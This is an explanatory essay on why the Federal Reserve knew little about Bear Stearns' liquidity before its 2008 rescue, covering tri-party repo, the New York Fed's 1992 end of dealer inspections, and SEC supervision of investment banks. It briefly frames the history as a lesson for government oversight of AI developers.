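# What the Federal Reserve could not see of investment bank liquidity before the Bear Stearns rescue, and what this implies for AI oversight

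## How investment banks were funded, and who could lend to them in a crisis

Bear Stearns was a New York investment bank that came within hours of bankruptcy in March 2008. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, lent to keep it open and then helped JPMorgan Chase, a much larger bank, to buy it. Bear Stearns was supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets but had no emergency money to lend. Because the Federal Reserve had not supervised the bank, it had a few hours on the night of 13 March to learn what SEC staff had been following for years. Governments could face the same difficulty with AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, if they ever had to rescue or restrain one at short notice.

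### A bank without depositors

An investment bank helps companies sell new shares and bonds, trades securities for its customers and for itself, and serves hedge funds (lightly regulated private investment funds) by holding their securities and lending to them. The trading happens in a broker-dealer, a firm registered with the SEC. The broker-dealer's parent is a holding company, which may also own banks and unregulated affiliates. A dealer needs a stock of bonds to trade them, so the group always owns many securities and must raise money to pay for them.

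Commercial banks fund their assets largely with deposits. In *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, his Senate testimony as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Geithner (2008) explained that investment banks had taken over many of the economic functions of commercial banks but financed large parts of their balance sheets with short-term loans in the repo market.

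A repo, short for repurchase agreement, is a loan in the form of a sale. The dealer sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. The lender hands over less cash than the securities are worth, and the difference is called the haircut. A loan of $95 against bonds worth $100 has a haircut of 5 percent. Riskier collateral has a bigger haircut. *Key Mechanics of The U.S. Tri-Party Repo Market*, by Copeland, Duffie and colleagues, gives typical haircuts for June 2012, some years after the crisis, of 2 percent on US government bonds, 5 percent on corporate bonds and 8 percent on shares.

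The haircut also limits how many securities a dealer can own. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2010), in *The Tri-Party Repo Market before the 2010 Reforms*, give the example of a dealer with $1 billion of its own money and a 5 percent haircut. The dealer buys $1 billion of securities, borrows $950 million against them, uses that cash to buy more securities, borrows $902.5 million against those, and so on. Its holdings can reach 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20 times its capital, or $20 billion. Dealers do not usually borrow to this limit, but the possibility of borrowing this much helps explain why they liked repo.

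Overnight loans suited both dealers and lenders. Dealers got large sums cheaply. Many of the lenders were money market funds, which must return cash to savers and companies on request, so they wanted to be repaid quickly. If a dealer began to look weak, a lender could also move its cash elsewhere the next day.

### One loan through one day

Most of this borrowing was "tri-party" repo, in which a clearing bank stood between the dealer and the lender, held and valued the collateral, and moved the cash. The two clearing banks were JPMorgan Chase, which served Bear Stearns, and Bank of New York Mellon. The tri-party repo market peaked at about $2.8 trillion in April 2008.

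In 2008, a dealer might have owned $100 million of corporate bonds and borrowed $95 million overnight from a money market fund. Its day would have gone roughly as follows.

Between 8:00 and 8:30 a.m., the clearing bank "unwinds" the loan. It puts $95 million into the fund's account and returns the bonds to the dealer, who needs them for the day's trading. The clearing bank lends the dealer the $95 million for this repayment, with the dealer's securities as collateral.

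Before about 10:00, the dealer's staff phone the fund and agree the amount, interest rate, term and kind of collateral for a new loan for the coming night. A standing contract between the dealer, the fund and the clearing bank fixes the haircuts in advance. The dealer and the fund do not routinely tell the clearing bank what they have agreed, so it finds out later in the day.

The dealer then buys and sells while the clearing bank keeps checking that the securities in the dealer's account are worth more than the daytime loan. By 4:30 p.m. the main settlement systems have closed and the dealer knows what it owns. Software helps it sort the securities into packages that each lender will accept. The new loan settles at around 5:00, when the fund's cash pays off the clearing bank and the bonds move into the fund's account for the night. At an annual rate of 2 percent, the fund earns a little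 under $5,300.

From the unwind until the evening, the clearing bank carried the whole risk of the dealer's failure. It took on that risk at 8:00, before it could know whether anyone would lend to the dealer at 5:00. Copeland and colleagues note in *Key Mechanics* that a clearing bank's exposure to one dealer could routinely exceed $100 billion. Martin, in *Stabilizing the Tri-Party Repo Market by Eliminating the “Unwind”*, put daytime credit across the market at more than a trillion dollars as late as 2011.

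The clearing bank could protect itself by refusing to unwind a dealer's repos. Its contract gave it that right, though some lenders did not know this before the crisis. A refusal would almost certainly have caused the dealer to fail, because it could no longer have delivered securities it had promised to others. Longer loans protected a dealer less than they seemed to, because the clearing banks unwound every repo every morning, including those with weeks left to run. A dealer that had borrowed for three months still needed its clearing bank's consent each day.

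### Why lenders with good collateral still run

Capital is assets minus liabilities, and it absorbs losses. Liquidity is the ability to pay what is due now, from cash or from assets that the firm can quickly turn into cash. A firm with enough capital can still run out of cash, and selling assets in a hurry to raise more can wipe out its capital. Suppose a firm has assets of $103 and debts of $100, so its capital is $3. If its lenders want a third of their money back tomorrow, and the firm has to sell a third of its assets at 10 percent below their value, it loses about $3.40 and becomes insolvent.

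Before 2008, most people in the business worried about unsecured lenders, who hold no collateral. These include buyers of commercial paper, which are short-term IOUs that companies sell to investors. They thought a lender holding bonds as collateral had no reason to panic. During 2007, Bear Stearns replaced most of its commercial paper with repo, which is short-term borrowing secured by collateral, and its treasurer presented the change to the credit rating agencies as evidence that the firm had learned its lesson. This account comes from *March 2008*, a chapter of the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis.

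This thinking was wrong. Seizing and selling a bankrupt dealer's collateral is troublesome, and the price may fall while the lender is selling. Some money market funds accepted ten-year bonds as collateral although their own rules barred them from owning anything maturing in more than thirteen months, so after a default they would have had to sell at once, into a falling market. A fund's investors might also withdraw their money if they read that it had lent to a failing dealer, whatever the collateral was worth. According to the FCIC's *March to August 2008*, the following chapter, William Dudley of the New York Fed told the commission that such lenders "tend to run rather than take the collateral".

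The morning unwind made running easier. Copeland and colleagues show this with a small game. Three lenders each decide whether to renew their loans to a dealer, which survives if at least two of them do. A lender gets S (success) if it renews and the dealer survives, O (out) if it leaves with its cash, and F (fail) if it gets caught in a default. S is better than O, and O is better than F. The payoffs for any one lender follow from those rules:

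| What the other two lenders do | It renews | It leaves, after an unwind | It leaves, with no unwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both renew | S | O | O |
| One renews | S | O | F |
| Neither renews | F | O | F |

Without the unwind, leaving is never better than renewing, because a lender that helps to bring the dealer down is caught in the failure too. With the unwind, the lender already has its cash by 8:30, so leaving is better whenever it expects the other two to leave. Two outcomes are then stable, one in which all three lenders renew and one in which none do. Depositors at a shaky bank are in much the same position. Good collateral makes F less bad, but a run remains possible as long as F is even slightly worse than O.

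It is less clear how much warning such a run gives. Geithner's testimony described a spiral in which lenders raise haircuts, dealers sell, prices fall and haircuts rise again, which a supervisor might see coming. Copeland and colleagues found almost no sign of this in tri-party repo between July 2008 and early 2010. Haircuts barely moved, and lenders who lost faith in a dealer stopped lending. But their data begin four months after Bear Stearns collapsed and cover a period when the Federal Reserve was offering dealers overnight loans, which may have calmed other lenders. The record suggests that Bear Stearns faced both gradual tightening and a sudden withdrawal. Crane Data, a news service for the money fund industry, reproduces the commission's finding that Bear's repo lenders asked for more collateral and higher interest through the autumn of 2007, then ran within a single week in March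 2008.

A drop in repo lending also did not prove that there was a run. In *Repo over the Financial Crisis*, Copeland and Martin found that repo activity fell much more in the bilateral market, which has no clearing bank between borrower and lender, and that at least part of the decline was not caused by clients leaving dealers they distrusted.

### Bear Stearns in 2007

Bear Stearns, an 85-year-old firm with about 14,000 employees, was the smallest of the five big independent investment banks, behind Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study of the emergency loan, puts the bank's total assets at nearly $400 billion in March 2008 and its overnight borrowing at between $50 billion and $70 billion in August 2007.

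Mortgages were a major business for Bear. It owned companies that made home loans, bundled the loans into securities and sold the securities to investors, taking a profit at each step. Bear handled so many mortgages that it always held a large stock of them, although executives liked to say that they were in the moving business rather than the storage business. In an interview with the FCIC (2010), Samuel Molinaro, its finance chief, attributed the collapse mainly to the panic among lenders and to the large inventories of loans and mortgage securities that Bear, as a leading underwriter, had to hold when the market turned.

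Bear also had little capital for its size. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) put Bear's leverage, assets divided by capital, at about 33 to 1. At that ratio, a fall of about 3 percent in the value of the assets wipes out the capital. At a hearing in May 2010, the FCIC used a stricter measure, assets divided by tangible equity, which excludes items such as goodwill. By that measure, Bear's leverage was nearly 38 to 1 in November 2007. Published ratios probably understated Bear's leverage, because the firm sold assets at the end of each quarter and bought them back at the start of the next, which its former treasurer called "window dressing".

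The trouble became public in June 2007, when two hedge funds that Bear managed collapsed under losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. The Inspector General describes Bear's direct exposure to the funds as minimal, but Bear chose to pay off the repo lenders of one of them and so took nearly $1.6 billion of subprime assets onto its own books. Those assets contributed to a $1.9 billion write-down in November. In the last quarter of 2007, Bear reported the first quarterly loss in its history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns* (2008).

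### Who could lend, and who could look

Congress founded the Federal Reserve largely to deal with runs. A lender of last resort lends to a firm when private lenders will not, taking the firm's assets as security so that it does not have to dump them. Commercial banks usually borrow through the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing arrangement for short-term loans against collateral. The law opened the window only to institutions that take deposits. The New York Fed routinely traded securities with investment banks, whose broker-dealers were among its primary dealers (the firms that trade with it directly), but it could not lend to them at the window. *Ten Years After Bear*, published by Money and Banking, points out that in a squeeze the system depended on banks borrowing from the Federal Reserve and passing the cash along.

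A bank will do that only if it is willing to bear the risk. If it is not, the Federal Reserve is in substance lending to the investment bank, and it needed Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to do so. This clause, which dates from 1932, allowed loans to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances", normally with the votes of five of the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors. The Federal Reserve needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, and the loan had to be secured to its satisfaction. Until March 2008, it had not lent under this clause since the Great Depression.

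The practical difficulty was the requirement that loans be secured. The Federal Reserve's lawyers took this to mean that officials must be reasonably confident, before lending, of getting all the money back. Officials had some basis for judging this with a commercial bank, because banks pledge collateral to the discount window ahead of time and examiners know the bank. Investment banks had never pledged risky assets there because they had no right to borrow. Section 13(3) therefore allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to an investment bank only if it could quickly value assets it had never valued before.

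Supervision in 2007 followed a different map.

| Part of the system | Who supervised it | Access to the discount window |
|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealers, including Bear's two | Industry self-regulatory bodies, with the SEC above them | No |
| Parent companies and unregulated affiliates of the five investment banks | The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets | No |
| JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup as whole groups | The Federal Reserve | Yes, through their banks |
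| The tri-party repo market as a whole | No single agency | Not applicable |

The SEC oversaw the parent companies through a voluntary program it had started in 2004, so its authority depended on their consent. The Federal Reserve's closest regular view of Bear's funding came indirectly, through its supervision of JPMorgan Chase, Bear's clearing bank and daytime lender. That view was limited because a clearing bank itself knew little at 8:00 in the morning about the loans its dealers would have by evening. The New York Fed had once inspected primary dealers itself but stopped in 1992, and a 1999 law then divided supervision among agencies by line of business.

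## The right to inspect: what the Federal Reserve gave up and what it could still see

A lender that may have to decide overnight whether to lend needs a way to examine the borrower beforehand. Until 1992, New York Fed staff regularly visited the primary dealers, checked them against standards the New York Fed had written, and followed their finances. No law made it their supervisor. It could visit because it chose which firms to trade with, and firms wanted the business and the prestige of being a primary dealer.

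### Why the visits stopped

In 1991 Salomon Brothers, a leading primary dealer, admitted submitting false bids at auctions of US government debt. *MF Global & NY Fed—Part 2* (Kotok, 2011) traces the end of the visits to that scandal. Kotok, an investment manager who went through old Federal Reserve transcripts, quotes Peter Fisher, a New York Fed official, telling colleagues in 1997 that the bank had revised its criteria for dealers after the scandal and dropped its "dealer surveillance" at the same time.

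The New York Fed announced the change on 22 January 1992, after consulting the Treasury, the SEC and others. Under its *Administration of Relationships with Primary Dealers* (1992), staff would no longer measure dealers against the Federal Reserve's own financial standards or make regular inspection visits.

The New York Fed was more concerned about a public misunderstanding than about the visits themselves, which it did not argue had failed. Because it picked the dealers and held them to standards, people had come to think that it regulated them, and the dealers drew some commercial value from the apparent endorsement. The bank wrote that it had never had formal authority over the dealers. It could not prosecute or fine a dealer for wrongdoing, yet it stood to take the blame when one cheated, as Salomon had.

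The bank also thought it could protect its own money by behaving like "any reasonably well-informed and responsible firm" assessing a trading partner, and it considered the dealers' existing regulators adequate. It had a practical motive too. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve were about to computerize their auctions and trading, and the bank hoped to deal with more firms, which would have been harder if it had to inspect each one.

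Gerald Corrigan, then president of the New York Fed, had been blunter in private. In a conference call on 9 January 1992, which Kotok quotes, he told colleagues that the only real solution he knew of was to give the Federal Reserve full regulatory authority. He added that the Federal Reserve had "never been crazy about" that idea and that it would be extremely hard to achieve politically.

Dealers still had to submit periodic reports on their capital and statistical reports on their activity in government securities. A broker-dealer needed at least $50 million of regulatory capital and had to stay above the warning levels set by the SEC or the Treasury. Bear Stearns had about $12 billion of equity in early 2008, so the $50 million minimum was not a meaningful test for a firm of its size. The New York Fed also reserved the right to look at the capital of a dealer's parent company if no capital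 standard applied to the parent. The policy contained no standard for liquidity.

The weak point in this reasoning was that it compared the Federal Reserve to an ordinary trading partner. Such a firm protects itself by taking good collateral, limiting its exposure and, when in doubt, trading with someone else. That was enough for the Federal Reserve's daily trading, in which it accepted only the safest bonds. But a lender of last resort has to lend when others are withdrawing, and may have to accept collateral that they have refused. The 1992 policy did not mention emergency lending, although Section 13(3) had been law for sixty years. The bank gave up the visits because it considered only the risks of its routine business when judging how much it needed to know.

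### The law of 1999

The agencies had divided supervision between them before the visits began. *Historical Review of "Umbrella Supervision"* (2008) recounts that in 1933 Congress prohibited affiliations between banks and firms that underwrote securities. The SEC oversaw securities firms from 1934, while the Federal Reserve continued to supervise banks and later also supervised the companies that owned them.

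The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let one company own a bank, a broker-dealer and an insurer. According to FindLaw, a legal information service, the Act made the Federal Reserve the "umbrella regulator" of the parent company, while each subsidiary answered to the agency for its own line of business: the SEC for broker-dealers, state authorities for insurers, and banking regulators for banks.

As umbrella supervisor, the Federal Reserve was to understand the whole group's finances, make sure that the parent company had adequate information systems and controls, and spot threats to the bank from the group's other businesses. It was also to avoid interfering with the other agencies and rely as far as possible on their reports and on public information. The Minneapolis Fed's *Have we only just begun*, written soon after the Act passed, warned that the arrangement would need coordination between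 regulators that was difficult to achieve.

All of this depended on the group owning a bank. JPMorgan Chase did, so the Federal Reserve could examine its parent company. Bear Stearns stayed outside the system for bank groups, and Congress created no compulsory alternative. According to an archived encyclopedia entry on the *Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act*, the law gave neither the SEC nor any other agency authority to regulate large investment bank holding companies.

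The omission especially mattered for liquidity because investment banks kept their liquidity pools, the cash and easily sold securities meant for emergencies, at the parent company. If Bear had belonged to a bank group, the Federal Reserve would still have learned about its broker-dealers largely from the SEC, but it would have had a legal right to ask the parent company how much cash it had.

The investment banks preferred to be independent of the Federal Reserve. In *Systemic Risks and the Bear Stearns Crisis*, Halloran (2009), then a senior SEC official, recalls that they were adamant about avoiding a banking regulator because they feared it would make them borrow less. They accepted the SEC as supervisor of their parent companies in 2004 and 2005 only because European regulators had said they would otherwise do the job themselves in Europe.

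European central banks did not have this problem in the same form. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, pointed out in March 2008 that in Britain, Switzerland and the euro area commercial and investment banks were "one and the same thing". When a central bank there lent to its usual borrowers, it was already lending to investment banks.

A clause in the 1999 law, the U.S. Congress' *106th Congress Public Law 102*, exempts certain overdrafts incurred for a primary dealer in the same group as the bank, on condition that the New York Fed monitors the dealer and receives its reports. The New York Fed had stopped this monitoring seven years earlier. Congress may only have been reusing old wording, but the clause preserved the impression the New York Fed had tried to correct.

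### What reached the Federal Reserve by early 2008

At a hearing in May 2010, the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described the New York Fed as charged with being the Federal Reserve's "eyes and ears on Wall Street". Its several sources together covered the market fairly well. They gave it much poorer information about how much cash one firm had and how long it would last, which was the question that came up on 13 March.

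The most regular source of information was a set of statistical forms, the FR 2004 series, on which primary dealers reported their holdings, trading and borrowing in government securities and some other bonds. The forms were meant for following the market, and totals are good enough for that. Suppose two dealers each report $60 billion of overnight repo. The first has a parent with $20 billion in cash and dozens of lenders who have stayed with it through earlier scares. The second has a parent with $2 billion in cash and gets most of its loans from three nervous money market funds. These dealers could look identical on a form that covers only positions and borrowing, even though the second might fail within a week.

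The capital reports had a different defect, which was that they would have been reassuring. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, testified at a hearing on 3 April 2008 that Bear's capital exceeded the required levels throughout its last week, including at the moment of its sale (Senate Banking Committee, *Financial Regulators*, 2010). Even a daily capital report would have shown the firm in compliance until it was sold.

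Supervising the clearing banks gave the Federal Reserve a closer view of investment bank borrowing. Its examiners could ask JPMorgan Chase how much it lent Bear during the day and what collateral it held. But their job was to judge whether JPMorgan was safe, not Bear. JPMorgan's books also left out Bear's bilateral repo, although they covered its tri-party repo, and they could not show whether hedge funds were thinking of moving their cash from Bear to another dealer. Cox listed such withdrawals among the causes of Bear's collapse.

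Much of the Federal Reserve's other information came from talking to people in the market. Over six weeks in early 2008, New York Fed staff surveyed hedge funds and one property investment trust about the haircuts they faced. William Dudley, who ran the bank's market operations, presented the results on 18 March to the Federal Open Market Committee (2008), which sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee March 18, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008) show that the average haircut on three-month loans against bonds of government-sponsored agencies rose from 1.0 percent on 3 March to 1.3 percent on 10 March, when individual answers ranged from zero to 5 percent.

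These numbers showed how quickly lenders were becoming more cautious, but they were a poor guide to Bear. The hedge funds were reporting what they had to put up themselves, often when borrowing from dealers, while Bear's survival depended on the terms that money market funds offered it. Dudley's staff also sorted the answers by type of collateral and length of loan, without names. A range from zero to 5 percent suggests that lenders treated some borrowers far worse than others, and the averages hide those differences.

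The Federal Reserve's knowledge of mortgage losses was limited in the same way. Halloran remembers a New York Fed chart that reached him at the SEC in November 2006 and showed defaults above 10 percent on adjustable-rate subprime mortgages. He took it to the SEC division that supervised the investment banks and asked whether the banks might be in trouble. The New York Fed had measured the losses across the country, but the SEC was the agency that could ask Bear how many of those mortgages it held.

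That left the SEC itself as a source. According to Cox's testimony, contact between the SEC and the New York Fed had been regular and growing since August 2007, with office visits, conference calls, many emails and a joint project among supervisors on risk management. In Bear's last week the New York Fed passed on rumours it was hearing in the market, and the SEC passed back information on Bear's operations and finances. The SEC had been following Bear's liquidity daily since the previous summer, so it had the most useful figure, but the Federal Reserve could get it only by knowing what to ask for and if someone at the SEC chose to share it. The two agencies did not sign a general agreement on sharing information until July 2008.

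### "We know our counterparties"

On the evening of Monday 10 March, three days before Bear told the authorities it was about to fail, the Federal Open Market Committee (2008) held a conference call to approve a new program. The Federal Reserve would lend primary dealers up to $200 billion of Treasury securities for 28 days at a time, against collateral that included mortgage securities. This meant accepting worse collateral than usual from firms it did not supervise, and several members wanted to know how much the New York Fed could tell them about those firms.

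Dudley first said that credit risk would increase but should be controllable, partly because "we know our counterparties". Commercial banks that bid at the Federal Reserve's existing loan auctions had to meet the credit standard of the discount window. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, asked whether there would be an equivalent standard for dealers and whether the Federal Reserve had the capacity to apply it. Dudley answered that the New York Fed would make a judgement, but that it did not have "the same level of knowledge about the institution" because it was not the main supervisor.

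Dennis Lockhart of the Atlanta Fed asked whether any primary dealer was known to be in serious condition. Dudley replied that the New York Fed could limit its exposure to dealers it had less confidence in. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed then asked whether the New York Fed could evaluate Bear specifically and turn it away, and what that would do to Bear. Dudley said that the SEC was watching the dealers' financial strength and that any refusal would stay private. In his briefing earlier in the call, he had mentioned Bear only to report rumours of funding difficulties and that its share price had fallen 14 percent at one point that day, which any newspaper reader could have known by the next morning.

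Some officials who gave evasive answers may have been discreet rather than ignorant, since dozens of people were on the line and a careful official might not discuss one firm's finances in front of them. Dudley's reply to Rosengren is harder to explain that way, because it was a general statement about what the New York Fed knew, and others on the call took it to be true. Randall Kroszner, a governor, observed that having good relations with a supervisor was different from being the supervisor. Fisher said that the Federal Reserve could "fly blind for a little time" but needed to know where this would end, and predicted that critics would accuse it of "almost lending blind".

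Geithner seemed to have less faith in supervision than Fisher did. He told the committee that the New York Fed was in close touch with the dealers' supervisors, but that even they had a limited ability "to understand in real time" what was happening inside the firms. Fuller access might therefore have helped less than Fisher hoped. Geithner thought the risk of lending to the dealers was not dramatically different from the risk the Federal Reserve already took in lending to commercial banks, apart from its "limited supervisory reach" over at least five of the dealers.

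In 1992 the New York Fed had counted on being able to stop doing business with a dealer, as any other firm could. In 2008 Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked whether barring a weak dealer might hasten its failure, and whether the Federal Reserve had the right information to take such a step. Geithner, the New York Fed's president, agreed that the Federal Reserve faced that risk. He said that barring a dealer would be a consequential act, and that the Federal Reserve would be responsible "in some sense" for contributing to its failure.

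### Law or choice

In testimony from January 2010 (House Oversight Committee, 2012), Geithner wrote that the Federal Reserve, "under the law, had no role in supervising or regulating" investment banks, although Congress had given it the duty to provide liquidity in a crisis. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, had made a similar point in the call of 10 March, when he spoke of "deficiencies in our regulatory system" and attributed part of the trouble to the American division between commercial and investment banks.

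Kotok argues that the New York Fed did not need Congress to get information from primary dealers, because it chose the dealers and set the terms on which they joined. It once had a surveillance team but disbanded it. He cites a book in which Gretchen Morgenson and Josh Rosner report that some Federal Reserve officials considered the 1992 decision "a dangerous delegation of an important duty". Kotok thinks the New York Fed could at any time have gone back to making surveillance a condition of being a primary dealer.

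Geithner was right about supervision. No statute gave the Federal Reserve power over Bear's parent company, so it could not have ordered Bear to hold more cash, borrow for longer or own fewer mortgages. But the law is a much weaker explanation for the missing information, because the Fed could get information from dealers without legal authority over them. The New York Fed had no such formal authority when its staff were visiting dealers. The 1992 policy also disclaimed any authority, yet it required dealers to report their capital, bid at Treasury auctions and supply the trading desk with market information. A dealer that did these things badly could lose its status. A weekly statement of the parent company's cash and the loans falling due would have been one more condition of the same kind.

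Events after the rescue also weaken the legal explanation. On 16 March the Federal Reserve opened a new lending program to all primary dealers. On 3 April Bernanke assured the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed was working effectively with the SEC and the firms and that "we have the information we need". He may have made the situation sound better than it was, but Congress had passed no new law in those two and a half weeks. The dealers had, however, gained access to emergency loans and a strong reason to cooperate with the lender.

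Fisher had anticipated this, and on 10 March he urged his colleagues to use the new program as leverage over the dealers in the longer run. Geithner sympathized, but said that the Federal Reserve could not make its help conditional on a new regulatory regime during a market panic. He was probably right about that evening, but his argument does not apply to the previous sixteen years, when the New York Fed could have asked for better reports without causing alarm.

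The critics' case also has gaps. Kotok's main evidence that surveillance worked is Drexel Burnham Lambert, an investment bank that failed in February 1990, while the visits were still going on. He quotes a January 2010 letter to the Senate in which Bernanke credits the Federal Reserve with helping to wind Drexel down without wider damage. In that passage, however, Bernanke attributes the success to the Federal Reserve's supervision of the banks that settled Drexel's trades and to its knowledge of the payment system, and does not mention the visits to dealers. The Federal Reserve still supervised the clearing banks in 2008. So although Drexel is good evidence that inside knowledge is valuable, it is weak evidence that the 1992 decision destroyed that knowledge.

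Drexel also shows how inspectors on the old visits might have looked in the wrong place. Its broker-dealer and its government securities dealer were solvent, but got into difficulty because their parent failed. The New York Fed's relationship was with the dealer, so inspectors at Bear might not have spent their time on the parent's cash. Inspectors who shared the general faith in good collateral might also have examined Bear's books and found no cause for concern.

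It is also unclear how hard the New York Fed could have pushed. Its only real sanction was to stop trading with a firm. It had about twenty primary dealers in March 2008, and the large investment banks were among the most important. Dropping one for refusing to hand over liquidity data would have hurt the Treasury's auctions and signaled to the market that something was wrong. The investment banks had already shown how much they disliked the idea of a banking regulator. But they valued the title of primary dealer, and a demand for information is a much smaller burden on a firm than a demand that it borrow less. The New York Fed would probably have got much of what it asked for, at least if it had asked all the dealers together in a year when markets were calm.

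The worry behind the 1992 policy was reasonable too. An agency that inspects firms without power over them can give the public false comfort. Lenders may assume that someone responsible has checked the books, and ask fewer questions themselves. Corrigan described a remedy to his colleagues, full authority over the firms, but the Federal Reserve did not much want it and did not expect to get it. Withdrawing the inspectors reduced the false comfort, but the Federal Reserve might still have to lend to these firms one day.

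Geithner later gave a less legalistic account. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Closed Session* (2009), the transcript of a private conversation with its members that November, he described gaps in the oversight of investment banks and of markets such as tri-party repo. But he also said there had been "a deep skepticism" about the value of supervision and that officials had not used their existing authority aggressively enough. He was speaking of regulators in general, and most of his examples came from banking and mortgages, but the remark fits the primary dealers well. The law gave the Federal Reserve no control over Bear, but the Federal Reserve lacked figures in good part because of its own earlier decision, which nobody had seen a reason to reverse.

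It did not reverse that decision after the crisis either. In January 2010, two days before Bernanke sent his letter on the benefits of supervision, the New York Fed issued a revised policy on primary dealers in which, as Kotok notes, it again disclaimed any supervisory role and relied on what the dealers reported. By then this mattered less for the biggest firms, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve supervises by law. The Federal Reserve still did not supervise smaller dealers outside bank groups, just as it had not supervised Bear. The New York Fed admitted one of them, MF Global, as a primary dealer in February 2011. MF Global went bankrupt that October, amid confusion over some $600 million of its clients' assets. Kotok thinks a surveillance team might have made a difference to MF Global or to Bear.

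## How the SEC supervised the investment banks

From 2004 the SEC had regular access to internal information about the big investment banks, which the New York Fed had given up in 1992. This access covered their parent companies, where the banks kept their emergency cash. SEC staff received risk figures from Bear Stearns every month, and by 2006 they had noticed several weaknesses in its mortgage business. The SEC did little to make Bear correct these weaknesses, and officials have since disagreed about whether it lacked the power or failed to use it.

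### A trade with the banks

Halloran recalled that the banks accepted the SEC as supervisor because of pressure from Europe. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's September 2008 audit of the program, a European Union directive required the European affiliates of US broker-dealers to show that a regulator supervised their whole group, from the parent company down. A bank that could not show this faced extra capital charges, or might have had to put its European businesses under a separate holding company in Europe. In June 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the groups itself.

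The SEC had no legal power over the investment banks' parent companies, so it let a bank's broker-dealer apply for an exemption from the standard capital rule if the parent company consented to supervision of the whole group. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets ran this arrangement, called the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program.

The exemption was valuable because of how broker-dealers calculate their capital. A broker-dealer must deduct an amount from its capital for the securities it owns, since their prices may fall before it can sell them. Under the standard rule, the SEC sets the percentage to deduct for each type of security. Under the alternative method, the firm uses its own statistical models to calculate much of the deduction. The models' main output is value at risk (VaR), the amount that the firm's losses will stay within, with a given probability, over a given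 period. A one-day VaR of $30 million at 99 percent means that the model predicts a larger loss on about one trading day in a hundred.

Suppose the fixed deduction on $10 billion of bonds is 5 percent, or $500 million. If the firm's other trades offset most of the risk, a model that accounts for them might reduce the deduction to $200 million, freeing $300 million of capital to support more trading. Trading and Markets said its version was stricter than the international standard for banks because it required firms to add fixed charges to the model's result.

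Seven firms joined the SEC's program. The SEC left group supervision of two, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, to the Federal Reserve. It supervised the other five directly, including Bear Stearns, which it approved for the program in November 2005.

### What a bank agreed to

| Subject | What the bank had to do |
|---|---|
| Group capital | Calculate a capital ratio under the Basel standards, the international rules for bank capital, and notify the SEC if it fell or seemed likely to fall below 10 percent |
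| Broker-dealer capital | Hold at least $1 billion before deductions for market and credit risk and $500 million after them, and notify the SEC if the first figure fell below $5 billion |
| Risk controls | Run and document a system for managing risk across the group |
| Reports | File financial data monthly and quarterly, and supply whatever else the SEC needed to judge the group's risks |
| Inspection | Open the books of the parent and of any affiliate without its own main regulator, and hand over other regulators' inspection reports |
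| Liquidity | Keep enough at the parent company to last a year without unsecured borrowing |

The Basel ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A bank can therefore borrow heavily and still comfortably exceed the SEC's threshold. For example, a bank with $12 billion of capital and $400 billion of assets has leverage of about 33 to 1. If the risk weights reduce those assets to $100 billion, its Basel ratio is 12 percent, which is above the threshold.

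Trading and Markets did not consider even the 10 percent capital ratio a requirement. It told the auditors that a parent company only had to report its ratio, and that falling below 10 percent would trigger certain duties but not necessarily break a rule. It also insisted that it had always had broad authority to make a bank raise capital or shrink, because the program's rules let the SEC impose extra conditions. The auditors found no record of the division formally requiring Bear to raise capital before March 2008, or informally pressing it to. They wrote that the division "acted as though it did not believe it had a mandate" to do so while the ratio stayed above 10 percent.

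The SEC clearly lacked the power to take over a failing parent company and wind it down in an orderly way, because American regulators could step in only at subsidiaries such as broker-dealers and banks. In July 2008, SEC chairman Cox asked Congress for a compulsory program that would let the agency restrict a bank's operations step by step as its capital or liquidity fell, and eventually make it sell whole lines of business.

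### Thirteen monitors and seven inspectors

About 13 people with backgrounds in economics, accounting and finance monitored the banks. They worked in teams of three, so some must have covered more than one bank. They read the filings but learned most of what they knew from regular meetings and informal talks with the banks' staff, so their view of Bear depended heavily on what its risk managers understood and chose to tell them. They reported the main points to senior officials in monthly memos.

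Inspection was supposed to provide an independent check. Until March 2007, a separate part of the SEC, the Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations, inspected the groups. Cox then moved the work to Trading and Markets, after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a clearer division of duties. He wanted the people who tested a bank's controls to work alongside those who talked to it every month. The new unit had two inspectors in Washington, five in New York and no head. It completed no inspections in the 18 months after the transfer. Trading and Markets replied that it had carried out three, that two of the reports were nearly ready, and that the market turmoil had slowed the work.

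The gap was longer for Bear. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, neither office inspected Bear's group-wide risk management between the inspection for its application in 2005 and its collapse.

The SEC approved four of the five banks before the inspection process had ended. At Bear, the inspectors found that the firm did not keep its internal auditors' working papers, and both SEC offices agreed that Bear had to settle this before it could join. Bear promised in writing to keep the papers, and the SEC approved the firm in November 2005. The inspectors finished their report in December, and Bear answered it in January 2006. Trading and Markets maintained that the commissioners knew how far the inspections had got. It also said that its staff had confirmed Bear kept its promise by later using the working papers, but the auditors thought that nobody had properly checked.

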